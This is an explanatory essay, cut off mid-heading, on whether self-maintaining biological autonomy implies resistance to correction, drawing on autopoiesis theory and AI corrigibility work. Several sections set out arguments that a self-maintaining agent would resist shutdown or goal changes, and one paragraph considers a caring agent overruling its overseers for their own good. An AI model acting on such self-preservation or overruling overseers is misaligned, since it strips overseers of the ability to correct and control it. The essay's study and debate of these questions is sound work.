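# Does biological autonomy require self-maintaining goals that resist correction?

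## What biological autonomy and correction mean

Biological autonomy is the capacity of a system to produce, maintain and regulate itself, and so to set the norms by which its activity succeeds or fails. Theoretical biologists use the idea to explain what sets organisms apart from machines. Corrigibility, a term from AI safety research, is an agent's disposition to let its overseers stop it, redirect it or change its goals without resisting or manipulating them. The two literatures seldom cite each other, but both raise the question of whether a system that is autonomous in the biologists' sense must also have a drive to survive and stay independent, and would therefore resist correction. Some writers give reasons to think it would. Others argue that autonomy leaves room for correction, and still others that resistance comes from having goals at all, whether or not the system maintains itself.

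A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient is about the simplest case of biological autonomy. Its sensors respond to changes in sugar concentration by altering how often its flagella, the rotating filaments that propel it, change direction. On average, this moves it toward more sugar. The sugar supplies the reactions that rebuild the bacterium, including its sensors and flagella, so a bacterium that stops finding food eventually falls apart. A thermostat also measures something and acts on the result, but the warmth of the room doesn't build or repair the thermostat. If the room goes cold, the thermostat stays intact, and only the person who set the temperature is worse off.

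To say that survival is the bacterium's goal goes beyond the description so far, and to say that a machine organised in the same way would resist an engineer trying to switch it off goes further still.

### Self-production

Most current accounts of biological autonomy go back to autopoiesis, or self-making, an idea the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the early 1970s. *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) defines an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produce components. Through their interactions, the components must continually regenerate the network, and they must make the machine a distinct unit in the space where they exist.

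A cell fits the definition because its enzymes, the proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions, help make the material of its membrane. The membrane in turn holds the enzymes and their raw materials together so the reactions can continue. A car does not fit, because factories make its parts and running the car does not help make them. Maturana and Varela call such machines allopoietic, meaning that they produce something other than themselves.

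Maturana and Varela derive autonomy from this definition. They write that autopoietic machines "subordinate all changes to the maintenance of their own organization". By organisation they mean the network of relations, not the material, so a cell may replace its molecules many times and remain the same system. A living system that failed to subordinate its changes in this way would disintegrate, so the subordination is necessary for a living system to exist at all. Maturana and Varela do not mean that living systems have a will to live, and they call them "purposeless". In their view, purposes belong to the descriptions that observers give.

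Varela soon wanted a notion that covered more than the chemical production of components. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) traces this wider notion to his work of 1978 and 1979, where he proposed that every autonomous system is "organizationally closed", meaning that its processes depend on one another in a circle. Autopoiesis is the case in which those processes produce physical components. Later writers in this tradition have suggested that other networks might close in other ways, including patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, and social habits. If they are right, a system could be autonomous without a metabolism, which is why the theory bears on artificial agents. Varela (1997) described organisms as "autonomous, not heteronomously directed", where "heteronomously directed" means governed by something else.

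### Closure and precariousness

Closure means that a system's processes or parts depend on one another to keep existing. Rubin and colleagues list eight versions of the idea, and the differences matter because cycles are common in nature. Water evaporates, falls as rain, runs to the sea and evaporates again, but few people would call the water cycle autonomous. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, complain that the theory of autopoiesis lacks a clear account of what distinguishes a living cycle from cycles like this one.

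Their answer starts from the notion of a constraint. Take a process in which A turns into B over some stretch of time τ. Something, C, is a constraint on that process if it meets two conditions:

1. The process goes differently, as far as B is concerned, under the influence of C than without it.
2. The features of C that make this difference are the same at the end of τ as at the start.

An enzyme meets both conditions, because it greatly speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged, even though it binds to the reacting molecule. Over time, though, enzymes decay and the cell has to replace them. Ribosomes do this by assembling new proteins from the sequence in messenger RNA, which they read without using it up. The ribosomes and the RNA are therefore constraints on the slower process that produces the enzyme. Montévil and Mossio describe this as one constraint depending on another. Closure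 of constraints occurs when these dependences form a circle, so that the constraints help maintain one another. An inclined plane constrains a ball rolling down it, but there is no closure because the rolling does not make or repair the plane.

The cell's membrane appears to fit the same pattern. It controls what enters and leaves while keeping its own structure, and it depends on reactions inside the cell for its material. Alvaro Moreno and Mossio later built a general theory of biological autonomy on this version of closure. Montévil and Mossio leave open whether such closure is unique to life, since some complex chemical systems might also have it.

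A circle of this kind is precarious, meaning that its processes would run down if the rest of the system stopped supporting them. In *Every body's gotta eat*, Kathryn Nave (2022) shows what this adds with the example of the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which keeps the transmission network at 400 kilovolts by calling up reserves when demand rises. The control centre itself runs on electricity. If it failed at its task for long enough, its backup generators would run out and it would stop, so in a weak sense it depends on its own success. But its transistors and wires would survive the blackout, and it could carry on as before when the power came back. A cell's enzymes and membrane would not last in the same way, because their existence, and not just their activity, depends on the activity they make possible.

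Precariousness also distinguishes an autopoietic system from a sophisticated thermostat. Maturana and Varela encourage the comparison by calling autopoietic machines homeostatic, with their own organisation as the quantity held constant. The cybernetician Ross Ashby had already treated survival as nothing more than stability under disturbance, which would make the difference between a cell and a pendulum one of degree. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, reject this interpretation because autopoiesis requires self-production from unstable components, and a pendulum has neither. Raginsky (2023), however, argues in *Biological Autonomy* that a modern branch of control theory, one that does not fix inputs and outputs in advance, gives a better framework for biological autonomy than the tradition of Maturana and Varela.

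### When an autonomous system acts

A cell can maintain itself without doing anything that counts as action, so agency takes more than self-maintenance. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde were dissatisfied with definitions common in robotics, which count anything with sensors and effectors as an agent. In *Defining Agency* (2009), they proposed three conditions as jointly necessary and sufficient for agency.

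Individuality requires that the system mark itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by making its membrane. A robot, by contrast, counts as one thing because its parts are bolted together and an observer finds it useful to treat them as a unit.

Interactional asymmetry requires that the system be a source of its dealings with the environment and not merely undergo them. Energy does not settle who the source is, since a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Nor do statistical correlations settle it, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off one move through the air in much the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look at who changes the terms of the interaction. Let S be the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. Each changes in a way that depends on both:

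dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E)

Both equations hold under a set of background conditions Q, and neither side has priority in them. A third equation, Δp = H(S), introduces the asymmetry. It holds only during certain intervals, when the agent's own state changes p, which is some of the conditions in Q. When the diver jumps, for example, the leg muscles change the conditions from firm ground to free fall, and gravity then drives the motion.

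Normativity requires that the system regulate these changes by a norm of its own, which it can meet or fail to meet. Unlike a planet, which cannot fail to follow its orbit, an agent can fail by its own norm and not only by an observer's expectations.

Some borderline cases show that no two of the three conditions are enough. A person with Parkinson's disease has a self-maintaining body that produces the tremor, but no norm of the body governs it. A cell may benefit when water passes through its membrane by osmosis, but it does nothing to cause the flow. A kitten warmed by its mother meets a norm by staying within the range of temperatures in which it can live, but the mother is the one acting. The swimming bacterium meets all three conditions.

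The full definition combines these requirements with closure and precariousness. An agent is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would tend to run down without the others. The network also adjusts its coupling with the environment in ways that help to maintain some of its own processes. Because the definition requires this only for some processes, not every action has to serve the survival of the whole. The agent's norms come from its conditions of viability, the range of states and circumstances in which it can continue to exist. Adaptivity, the capacity to detect and reverse movement towards the limits of that range, is a further property that bare autopoiesis does not obviously include.

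### Other things called autonomy

In moral philosophy after Kant, an autonomous agent governs its conduct by rules it makes for itself. Bacteria do not do this. This meaning is easier to confuse with the biological one because Kant influenced both. Montévil and Mossio trace the idea of self-determining organisms to his *Critique of Judgement* (1790), where he described living things as self-organising. That description concerns how parts and wholes produce each other, and has no bearing on whether a creature can make its own rules.

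Engineers call a system autonomous when it runs without supervision. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) give the example of a self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system forms hypotheses, designs experiments for a robotic platform to carry out, and uses the results to form new hypotheses. Such a laboratory can work for long periods without human feedback, though people have prescribed its tasks and methods. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil liken this to biological self-regulation because both systems keep going by themselves. The likeness is real but limited, because the laboratory's experiments do not produce the laboratory, and its hardware would survive even if its hypotheses kept failing.

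In the AI safety literature, "autonomy" nearly always has the engineer's meaning, so a warning that highly autonomous systems may resist their operators is not yet evidence about systems that make and maintain themselves.

### Correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the term its present technical sense. It calls an agent corrigible if the agent "tolerates or assists" outside correction, and it lists four minimum requirements. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least report the fault. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

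Corrigibility depends on an agent's dispositions rather than its strength, so a system that would resist correction but is too weak to succeed is not corrigible. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build such a system. The concept barely applies to very simple systems. Anyone can switch off a thermostat, which cannot disable the switch or persuade its owner not to use it. The same is true of a bacterium, so biological cases can bear on corrigibility only indirectly, by showing what self-maintenance does and does not bring with it.

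The definition covers three kinds of correction: stopping a system, redirecting its behaviour, and changing its goals. Soares and colleagues describe shutdown as "a brute form of correction" and use it as a small model of the whole problem. Their formal results concern agents that maximise a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, and do not rely on assumptions about self-maintenance. Carey and Everitt (2023) give redirection more prominence in *Human Control*, where corrigibility requires an agent to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives three reasons why developers may need to change a system's goals after it is in use. They may have specified the goal badly, as when a model rewarded for pleasing its users becomes sycophantic; the system may have generalised wrongly from its training;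 or the developers may have changed their minds.

Theories of autonomy are about life, not the control of machines, so we mostly have to infer what they imply for each of these.

Stopping looks like the hardest case. Nave's control centre can be off for a week and lose only time. A long enough interruption destroys a system that has to keep rebuilding its own parts, because there may be nothing left to restart. An argument about shutdown that holds for one kind of system may therefore fail for the other.

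Redirection is much less threatening than stopping. An experimenter who moves the sugar changes where the bacterium swims but not its organisation. Maturana and Varela's formula allows for this, since an autopoietic system may change profoundly as long as its organisation survives. But steering the bacterium into poison is also redirection, and it destroys that organisation just as stopping the bacterium would.

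Programmers can in principle replace a machine's utility function and leave the rest of the machine alone. But if a norm arises from the way a system is organised, nobody can change it without changing what the system is. This may hold only for the most basic norms. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that others come from psychological and cultural life, and that individuals take on social norms that began outside them. Norms acquired in that way could presumably change again while the organism stayed alive.

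### Four claims that are easy to run together

An argument from self-maintenance to resistance needs four claims: that a system maintains itself, that it has a norm of doing so, that it has a drive to do so, and that it resists whoever interferes. Much of the disagreement is about which of these claims fails to follow from the one before it.

Theorists agree that living systems maintain themselves. Maturana and Varela asserted this in the strongest terms while denying that organisms have purposes, so at least two of the theory's founders saw no contradiction in accepting self-maintenance without purposes.

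Barandiaran and colleagues derive a norm from precariousness. They argue that because a cell will fall apart unless certain things happen, there is something it ought to do, for its own sake and not an observer's. Mossio and Bich (2014) reach a similar conclusion from closure, which they take to give a scientific grounding first for purposiveness and then for normativity. Rubin and colleagues report that Varela also moved in this direction. He came to see the mechanistic basis of the early theory as a limitation, and by 2002 he was defending purposes immanent in living things as a real feature of biology. The argument establishes an intrinsic norm in a modest sense, a standard of good and bad that comes from the system's own organisation. Starvation, for example, is bad for the cell without any designer having decided that it should be. The argument leaves open whether anything in the cell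 aims to meet that standard.

A drive would have to produce activity directed at staying in existence, and the cell undergoing osmosis shows that a system can meet its norm without any such activity. Nave makes a stronger claim than most, holding that a system with closure of constraints actively seeks the energy it needs and has its own existence as its goal. Terminology can make the step from a norm to a drive look smaller than it is. Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably, but only for minimal cases. They say that desires and intentions would require more elaborate forms of agency, so their usage doesn't imply that every bacterium desires to live.

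To resist correction, an agent must also be able to counter the people who correct it, and must do so in response to what they are doing. A bacterium swims away from a toxin whether a technician added it or it drifted in, so it is not responding to the technician. Interference can sometimes serve the norm of self-maintenance. Barandiaran and colleagues use the examples of a mother cat moving her kitten and a surgeon cutting into a patient, where one agent's action satisfies a norm that belongs to the other. Resistance may also arise without self-maintenance, because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay in operation until it has achieved it. This instrumental self-preservation does not require a membrane or a metabolism.

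## The case that self-maintenance brings resistance to correction

The main theorists of biological autonomy did not set out to show that organisms resist correction, but their work contains most of the steps of an argument for it. With the missing steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. An organism exists only by its own activity, and ceases to exist if the activity stops for long enough.
2. Its continuation is therefore its basic norm, the standard by which other things are good or bad for it.
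3. Whatever threatens its continuation is therefore bad for it.
4. An agent acts on its norms.
5. An agent that maintains itself therefore acts against any correction that threatens its continuation.

The first three steps come from the philosopher Hans Jonas and from biologists who took up his ideas. The fourth is close to what many theorists mean by agency. The last is an inference, since Jonas and his followers wrote about hunger and death and didn't discuss overseers.

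### Jonas on metabolism and concern

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Jonas based his account of life on metabolism, the turnover of matter and energy by which an organism rebuilds itself. Unlike a stone, which remains the same stone by keeping its matter, an organism stays alive only by replacing its matter. Dheur and Saupe, who examine a short appendix to the book, report that Jonas thought DNA and the nerve cells of higher animals were exceptions to this replacement.

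Jonas calls this condition "needful freedom". In the review *"The Phenomenon of Life", by Hans Jonas*, Di Paolo explains that an organism is free because it is not attached to any particular collection of particles, and needy because it must always obtain more of them. Freedom and need grow together. An animal that can move can reach distant food, but moving uses stored energy and leaves the animal more precarious. On Jonas's account, an organism may come to depend on different things but always depends on something, so needful freedom is not a drive to be independent.

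The first premise closely follows *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality*, a lecture Jonas gave in Amsterdam in 1991, in which he said that an organism's existence is its own achievement. He also described life as saying yes to itself, since an organism makes its own continuation a value by striving to continue. A stone has nothing at stake, because it does not have to do anything to remain a stone. An organism can die, and whether it dies depends partly on what it does next, so Jonas thinks it has a concern, an interest in how things turn out.

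A chemist could accept everything Jonas says about metabolism and still see no concern for survival in it. Jonas replies that we are organisms ourselves and know from the inside what it is to strive to go on living. When we watch a bacterium swim away from a harmful chemical, we recognise a simple version of that striving. A mind without a body might treat the description of the bacterium as striving as only a convenient way of talking. Jonas's reply is more persuasive for a dog than for a bacterium, whose behaviour we can explain in full without supposing that anything matters to it. Someone who distrusts the comparison with ourselves can accept that organisms exist by their own activity without accepting that they are concerned for their survival.

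Jonas also qualified the second premise. He argued that if permanence were what mattered, life should never have started, because lifeless things last longer. What matters is what lasts, so "continuation" in the premise has to mean the continuation of a particular way of living.

Di Paolo finds another gap. He thinks Jonas has a firm argument that metabolism generates value, because it builds the conditions for its own continuation. Jonas also suggests that later forms of life, beginning with animals, bring in values of their own, but he supports this only with an intuition. Di Paolo asks when a new form of life would tend towards its own conservation, and whether its values could "transcend the central value they derive from, that of life itself". Jonas answers neither question. If an animal's values could transcend that of life, survival might be their source without outranking them.

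### Weber and Varela on self-interest

In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) argue that organisms have real purposes, a view Varela had come to accept before his death in 2001. Kant held that human beings cannot help judging organisms as if they had purposes, but cannot know whether they really do. Weber and Varela think that the theory of autopoiesis, combined with Jonas's philosophy, allows biologists to treat these purposes as real.

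Weber and Varela start from the cell, which must keep producing itself to remain an individual. Anything that reaches it from outside helps this process, hinders it or makes no difference. Sucrose, for example, becomes food only when a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to stay alive. They therefore distinguish an organism's environment, the physical impacts it receives, from its world, which is that environment evaluated from the standpoint of keeping itself going. They describe the two poles of this evaluation as attraction or rejection, approach or escape.

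This gives considerable support to the claim that self-maintenance brings resistance, because organisms themselves do the rejecting and escaping. Weber and Varela go further and say that self-production is "already and inevitably a self-affirmation", and that an "absoluteness of self-interest" emerges from it.

"Absoluteness" could mean two things. An organism's interest in continuing to exist might be absolute because it does not depend on any further purpose. A cell's survival matters to the cell whatever anyone else wants, whereas a hammer is worth keeping only as long as somebody has a use for it. Or the interest might be absolute because it overrides every other interest the organism has. Weber and Varela's reasoning supports the first meaning, since it shows where value begins and does not rank one value against another. The argument for resistance depends on something closer to the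 second. An organism whose interest in survival depends on no further purpose might still let someone stop it if other interests can outweigh that one.

Weber and Varela attribute to organisms the purpose of maintaining an identity and, like Jonas, deny that they are describing survival for its own sake. The difference hardly matters for a single cell, which dies if it loses its organisation, but it matters more for animals. Weber and Varela do not think that a many-celled organism is itself a higher-order autopoietic unit, and they locate its autonomy in "the configuration of its neural identity". An animal could in principle lose that configuration and keep its metabolism. Weber and Varela do not discuss whether this would be as bad for the animal as death.

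The step from self-production to self-interest is the most disputed part of the argument. Di Paolo himself objected in 2005 that self-production alone does not account for self-interest.

### From norms to action

Even if an organism's basic norm is to continue existing, the organism still has to act on that norm. Barandiaran and colleagues make this nearly true by definition, because they count a system as an agent only if it acts on a norm of its own, though they do not require every action to serve survival.

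Soto and Sonnenschein give a stronger version in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025). They are organicist biologists, who hold that the properties of a whole organism cannot be predicted from its parts alone. They argue that an agent imposes its norms on things outside it, as one organism does when it eats another, and that it must also anticipate outcomes and choose among options. They do not discuss overseers, but an overseer is also outside the agent. If the agent can foresee that a person is about to destroy it and can prevent this, the norm that leads it to eat also gives it a reason to interfere with the person.

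Those two conditions are demanding, but Di Paolo's summary of Jonas suggests how animals come to meet them. An animal can move toward what it needs, and emotion keeps it going until it gets there, so that need becomes desire and danger becomes fear. An animal that fears a correction can act against it before it happens, whereas a bacterium can respond only to chemicals that have already reached it. So if the argument is right, the simplest autonomous systems should resist correction very little, and those that can look ahead should resist it more.

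An organism that acts on its norms need not act on the same norm every time. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, ground norms in the self-maintenance of autonomous systems, as Weber and Varela do, but treat particular goals as temporary patterns that form and dissolve as an organism senses and moves. They connect these goals to self-maintenance through a network of means and ends that need not be a simple hierarchy. An organism pursuing one goal might neglect its survival for a while. Animals that die for their young seem to give up survival altogether, and anyone who holds that organisms ultimately act on a norm of continuation has to explain these cases.

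### Hossaini on machines that feed themselves

Jonas did not expect the machines of his time to have concerns. According to Di Paolo, he thought a goal-seeking machine gets its purposes from outside itself, and that its success or failure does not affect what it is made of. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) asks what would happen if engineers built machines for which this was not true.

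Hossaini, who works in the engineering department at King's College London, argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in the 1960s. Good imagined a machine clever enough to design a cleverer one, which would design a cleverer one still, until people were far behind. Hossaini objects that intelligence does not by itself motivate anything. He says that what people fear in these stories is agency, which he defines as the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions. Outside the legal, social and software senses of the word, agency has appeared only in living things. Evolution produced it in bacteria long before it produced intelligence. A virus outside a cell is inert, but a bacterium captures energy and uses it to maintain and reproduce itself. Following the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, Hossaini defines an autonomous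 agent as an autocatalytic system (one that makes the compounds its own chemistry requires) that can reproduce and can capture energy to do work.

From this he concludes that a machine could be dangerous with very little intelligence. In one of his examples, an experiment from 1998, a crude robot with a simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects because its limited vision and movement made the problem easier. Hossaini argues that if a machine like that could also produce its own replacements, it might spread as zebra mussels or smallpox did. He thinks attempts to teach machines morality miss this danger, and he would rather have engineers apply measurable standards. In the abstract he calls for a ban on machines harvesting energy directly from their environment, though in the body of the article he writes only of regulating it. He also proposes energy audits of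 digital systems, to detect any agents that may have emerged unnoticed on the internet, and containment methods borrowed from epidemiology.

The rule on energy has some merit as a way of keeping machines correctable. People can stop a machine that relies on them for power by cutting off the supply, and any machine that rebuilt itself would need a lot of power. But Hossaini treats seeking energy as the same thing as autocatalysis, when a machine can easily do one without the other. A solar-powered lawnmower collects its own energy but doesn't make any of its own parts. A machine that did make its own parts could take all its power from a socket, much as a farm animal eats what the farmer provides.

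His examples also show that organisms can be hard to control without resisting. Zebra mussels do nothing to stop people scraping them off, but they are hard to remove from a lake because there are so many of them and they keep breeding. A population of self-reproducing machines might be uncontrollable in the same way, even if no machine in it were disposed to resist. Hossaini comes closest to addressing resistance when he writes that the imperative to survive produces "hostility, docility and other behaviors associated with agency". He does not treat the mention of docility as a concession, but it is one, because if the need to survive can make an organism docile, it does not always favour resistance. An organism that depends on its keeper may do best by giving way.

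Soto and Sonnenschein replied to Hossaini in the same journal issue. They agree that organisms have an intrinsic goal of staying alive, but doubt that machines could acquire one. They argue that an organism's functions cannot be separated from its materials, while software can run on different hardware, and that every organism comes from an earlier organism and has a history that no artefact shares. They think the danger in AI comes from the people who design and use it. If their objection succeeds, Hossaini's machines are unlikely. The objection does not affect the claim that a system organised like an organism would have a reason to resist correction, since they and Hossaini start from much the same biology on that point.

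### Why a better goal would not remove the tension

Many problems with machines come from a badly chosen goal, and the obvious remedy is to choose a better one. The theory implies, however, that a better goal would not change the basic norm of a system that maintains itself.

If an engineer programs a robot to keep itself running, the robot has a goal of self-preservation, but that goal is separate from the robot. The engineer can delete the instruction and leave the motors and battery unchanged. A cell has no such instruction to delete. Removing its norm of continuing to exist would require changing it so that its parts no longer depended on its activity, and the result would not be a cell. Nor can an engineer give the robot this norm by programming it to value its own survival, because that does not make its motors decay when it fails. Weber and Varela similarly write that artefacts always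 point to an external purpose, whereas organisms have the purpose of keeping themselves in existence.

If the argument is right, the tension between self-maintenance and correction is built in. An overseer could teach a self-maintaining system to accept being stopped, and it might go on accepting this for years. Being stopped would still be bad for the system, though, and teaching could not change that without changing what the system is.

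The argument is strong on where the norm of self-maintenance comes from, but it does not settle how much weight that norm has. Nobody can remove a person's need for food while keeping the person alive, yet people go on hunger strike. A norm that cannot be replaced may still be outweighed by a learned one. The argument does rule out a self-maintaining system for which its own destruction is neither good nor bad.

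### Stopping, changing goals and redirecting

The argument is strongest when the correction is permanent shutdown. An overseer who intends to end the activity by which a system exists directly threatens its continuation, and it takes little further argument to conclude that this is bad for the system.

It is less clear that self-maintenance gives a reason to resist temporary shutdown. Most organisms die if their metabolism stops for long, but some bacteria survive famine as spores, which can remain dormant for years with almost no metabolism and then revive. If a machine that rebuilt its own parts could go dormant in this way, self-maintenance would give it no reason to resist a pause, provided that it was going to start again.

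Changing a system's goals threatens its continuation only in some cases. A rat that has learned to press one lever for food can learn to press another without harm to its body. A new goal that led the rat to stop eating would threaten its survival, so the norm of survival would count against that change. A change to the organisation from which the norms arise is a harder case. If what an animal maintains is the neural identity that Weber and Varela describe, then rewriting enough of its goals might destroy that identity while leaving a healthy animal behind. Someone who thinks self-maintenance brings resistance to correction could call this a kind of death and say that the animal has the same reason to resist it. This argument extends what Weber and Varela wrote. Learning changes some of an animal's neural organisation every day, so the argument also depends on a judgement about how much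 can change before the animal is no longer the same individual.

The argument is weakest for redirection. Weber and Varela say that only a small part of what happens around an organism matters to it, and that the rest falls outside its world. Under the basic norm, most instructions to do one thing instead of another would not matter to it either. A sheepdog directed to the left loses nothing it needs to stay alive. The norm counts against an instruction that leads the system into danger, uses more energy than it can recover, or keeps it away from food for too long. Otherwise, a self-maintaining system could follow another's directions all its life without harm to its organisation.

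## The case that autonomy leaves room for correction

A system can maintain itself without being isolated. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, defines autonomy as closed organisation combined with openness to matter. Some writers think an autonomous system can also be open to other agents.

These writers give three different reasons: living things can change their own goals, vulnerable creatures may come to care for those they rely on, and a system whose survival depends on others has a reason to fit in with them. None of the writers set out to show that an autonomous agent would be corrigible, so the step from each reason to corrigibility is partly an inference.

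### Kiefer on life and change

The argument that self-maintenance leads to resisting correction depends on the premise that an organism's basic concern is to remain the individual it is. Kiefer (2025) denies this in *On the possibility of deep alignment*. He thinks living agents tend towards variety and keep a particular form only because of the circumstances in which this tendency operates.

He measures variety by entropy. In information theory, the entropy H of a set of possible outcomes measures how uncertain the outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin with two heads has none. In physics, entropy measures roughly how many microscopic arrangements would look the same from outside, and the second law of thermodynamics holds that the total never falls. Kiefer thinks the two kinds of entropy are closely connected in living things.

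Kiefer begins with the example of a fire. The person who builds it arranges the logs so that air enters at the bottom and smoke leaves at the top, but once lit, the fire keeps itself going. The logs constrain the flow of energy. Kiefer calls life a "higher-order fire" because an organism's metabolism burns fuel and also builds the structures that channel the next round of burning.

The next step concerns behaviour. An organism's constraints encode what it knows, but on this account knowledge does not make it move. For that, Kiefer turns to models of intrinsic motivation, which explain behaviour without an external reward. His main example is empowerment, a measure of how much difference an agent's actions make to what happens next. It uses the mutual information between states S and actions A, which he breaks down in three equivalent ways:

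I(S;A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

I(S;A) = H(S) + H(A) − H(S,A)

H(S|A) is the uncertainty about the state that remains once we know the action. Suppose a robot at a crossroads picks one of four roads at random, and each road leads to a different town. H(S) is two bits, H(S|A) is zero, and the mutual information is two bits. If the steering breaks and the robot ends up in a random town whichever road it picks, H(S) and H(S|A) are both two bits, so the mutual information falls to zero. It is also zero if the motor fails and the robot stays at the crossroads, because H(S) is then zero.

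The second line expresses the same quantity in terms of the actions, which should be varied but still make sense given the states. In the third line, H(S,A) is the entropy of states and actions taken together. An agent that maximises the whole expression seeks variety in both, as long as the two stay closely linked. Kiefer calls this pattern constrained entropy maximisation and finds it in several other theories of motivation. He concludes that particular goals, such as finding food, are constraints on a more general drive.

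Kiefer pictures an organism's usual condition as a hollow in a landscape where height stands for free energy, a quantity that falls as entropy rises or as energy falls. Pain and death lie uphill, so the organism avoids them. But the landscape has other hollows, and the general tendency to move downhill does not favour this one. He therefore describes selfishness as something life has learned, and likens devotion to keeping one local structure at all costs to cancer. He accepts that much of what organisms do is directed at maintaining their own forms.

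The comparison with cancer has limits. Tumours change a lot as they grow, so they illustrate selfishness better than rigidity. A cancer cell also harms the body it belongs to, and it is far from obvious that an agent belongs to its overseer in that way.

### Revising one's own goals

Kiefer's argument bears most directly on correction when he discusses what he calls controller hacking, in which an agent modifies the structures that control its own behaviour. A conventional AI agent has an objective function, a formula that scores outcomes. It could consider changing the formula, but it would evaluate the change using the formula it already has. Kiefer concludes that nothing in such an agent could motivate it to replace its basic standard.

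Kiefer argues that living things often change their own goals. People change their habits, and organisms shift their bodies' set points. Even fear responses that seem innate can change permanently under the right conditions, and years of meditation can give people some control over their attention and desires. Kiefer explains this by how brains store goals. A goal is a fairly stable pattern in the brain's activity, and that activity can also alter the pattern, so in principle no level of control is immune to change.

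Kiefer thinks curiosity and exploration lead people into changes they could not have foreseen or wanted beforehand. He accepts that we can describe any particular choice, such as taking up meditation, as motivated by something the person already wants, but he thinks this description leaves out curiosity and exploration.

If Kiefer is right, rigid attachment to present goals is a feature of digital machines and not of life, and an agent organised like an organism would lack one strong reason to resist a change of goals. Kiefer is asking whether a machine could have values at all, and he thinks that programs running on ordinary digital computers cannot. He does not apply the argument to overseers.

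The argument is weaker on what organisms want. A running car also raises the entropy of the universe, but nobody thinks that is the car's aim. Kiefer answers that random variation in an organism's material affects what it does, whereas engineers design digital hardware to suppress such variation. That would make entropy one of the causes of behaviour, but calling it the organism's deepest desire requires further argument.

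An agent that maximised empowerment would also try to avoid being shut down, because being switched off would leave it in the same position as the robot with the failed motor. It might avoid an overseer who narrowed its options, too. Kiefer could reply that what matters is the variety of life as a whole, and he does suggest that dying is a form of change. But the empowerment formula measures a single agent's options, so his case is much stronger for accepting changes to goals than for accepting shutdown.

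An agent can be open to changing its goals without being open to changes that other people choose. A smoker who changes a deep habit by choosing to quit might still fight anyone who tried to force the change. Most of Kiefer's examples involve changes that agents choose for themselves. He also connects value with self-determination, which suggests that the agents he has in mind would want to direct their own revisions.

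A defender could point to upbringing. Kiefer mentions culture and education as ways of instilling values in an agent capable of having them. Children do not choose their first values, yet as adults they usually regard them as their own. So agents accept some changes from others without resisting, and an agent with no fixed underlying goal has less to protect from change.

But an agent that its overseers can influence is also open to influence from other people and from its own later experience, so it might learn to accept correction and then unlearn it. *Artificial Id* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this in machines. In the experiments it describes, controllers that lasted longer had more successors, and this alone selected an unintended physical strategy that helped them persist. The paper recommends surrounding any such drive with a lasting boundary that includes hard constraints.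 That boundary would close part of the system to revision, giving up some of the openness that Kiefer values.

Kiefer makes modest claims for "deep alignment". He considers plankton deeply aligned with humans, and says agreement on particular goals would also require a similar scale of agency and a shared culture or history of learning. He urges great caution about creating complex synthetic life.

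### Care that grows out of vulnerability

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, although Kiefer is a co-author. They accept that an embodied agent's basic drive is to persist, and argue that this drive can lead it to care for others.

They describe embodiment by two conditions, named with terms from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. Being-in-the-world means that the agent's sensors, moving parts and decision-making are part of the environment, so events there can alter them. Being-towards-death means that the agent drifts towards terminal states unless it acts to prevent this. Once in a terminal state, the agent cannot get out by any action. An agent that faces such states is mortal, and it is vulnerable to the extent that changes to its own parts make those states more likely.

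A mortal agent benefits from keeping many options open, so Christov-Moore and colleagues expect it to seek empowerment over long periods. Other agents may compete with it for resources, but they may also enable it to do things it could not do alone. An agent that looks far enough ahead therefore has a reason to keep its partners alive and able to act.

So far the agent helps others only because they are useful. Christov-Moore and colleagues add a second step, which concerns how an agent separates itself from the world. An embodied agent cannot fully control even its own body, so it cannot define "self" as whatever it controls perfectly. It has to learn which parts of the world change reliably along with its own states. If a partner coordinates with it closely enough, the agent may include the partner in its "self", and it would then protect the partner's options as it protects its own. They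 suggest that something similar explains why social animals identify so quickly with others that imitate them or move in time with them.

The simulations they cite only partly support this. In one study, two agents each had to keep their internal condition within limits to survive. Agents that could only observe their partner's condition did not help it. They helped only when their own drive included the partner's departures from a healthy state. In another study, an agent that sought the greatest variety of future paths gave up some freedom of action so that a pet could move about more, but this happened when the agent's representation of the world included the pet's states. Both results show that an agent can look after another without an explicit rule to be kind. But in both studies the other's condition was already part of the agent's drive or its representation of the world, and vulnerability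 was supposed to explain how it came to be there.

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist "might resist shutdown or correction". They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares priorities with people. They also expect an agent that has learned how hard some things are to undo to be careful about irreversible actions. That caution would be welcome, but it would presumably also lead the agent to avoid permanent shutdown, which is irreversible.

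Caring for people is also different from accepting their corrections. A parent who loves a toddler doesn't let the toddler decide when to cross the road. An agent that cared for its overseers might likewise overrule them for their own good, which would be more dangerous if it was wrong about what was good for them.

### When the dependence ends

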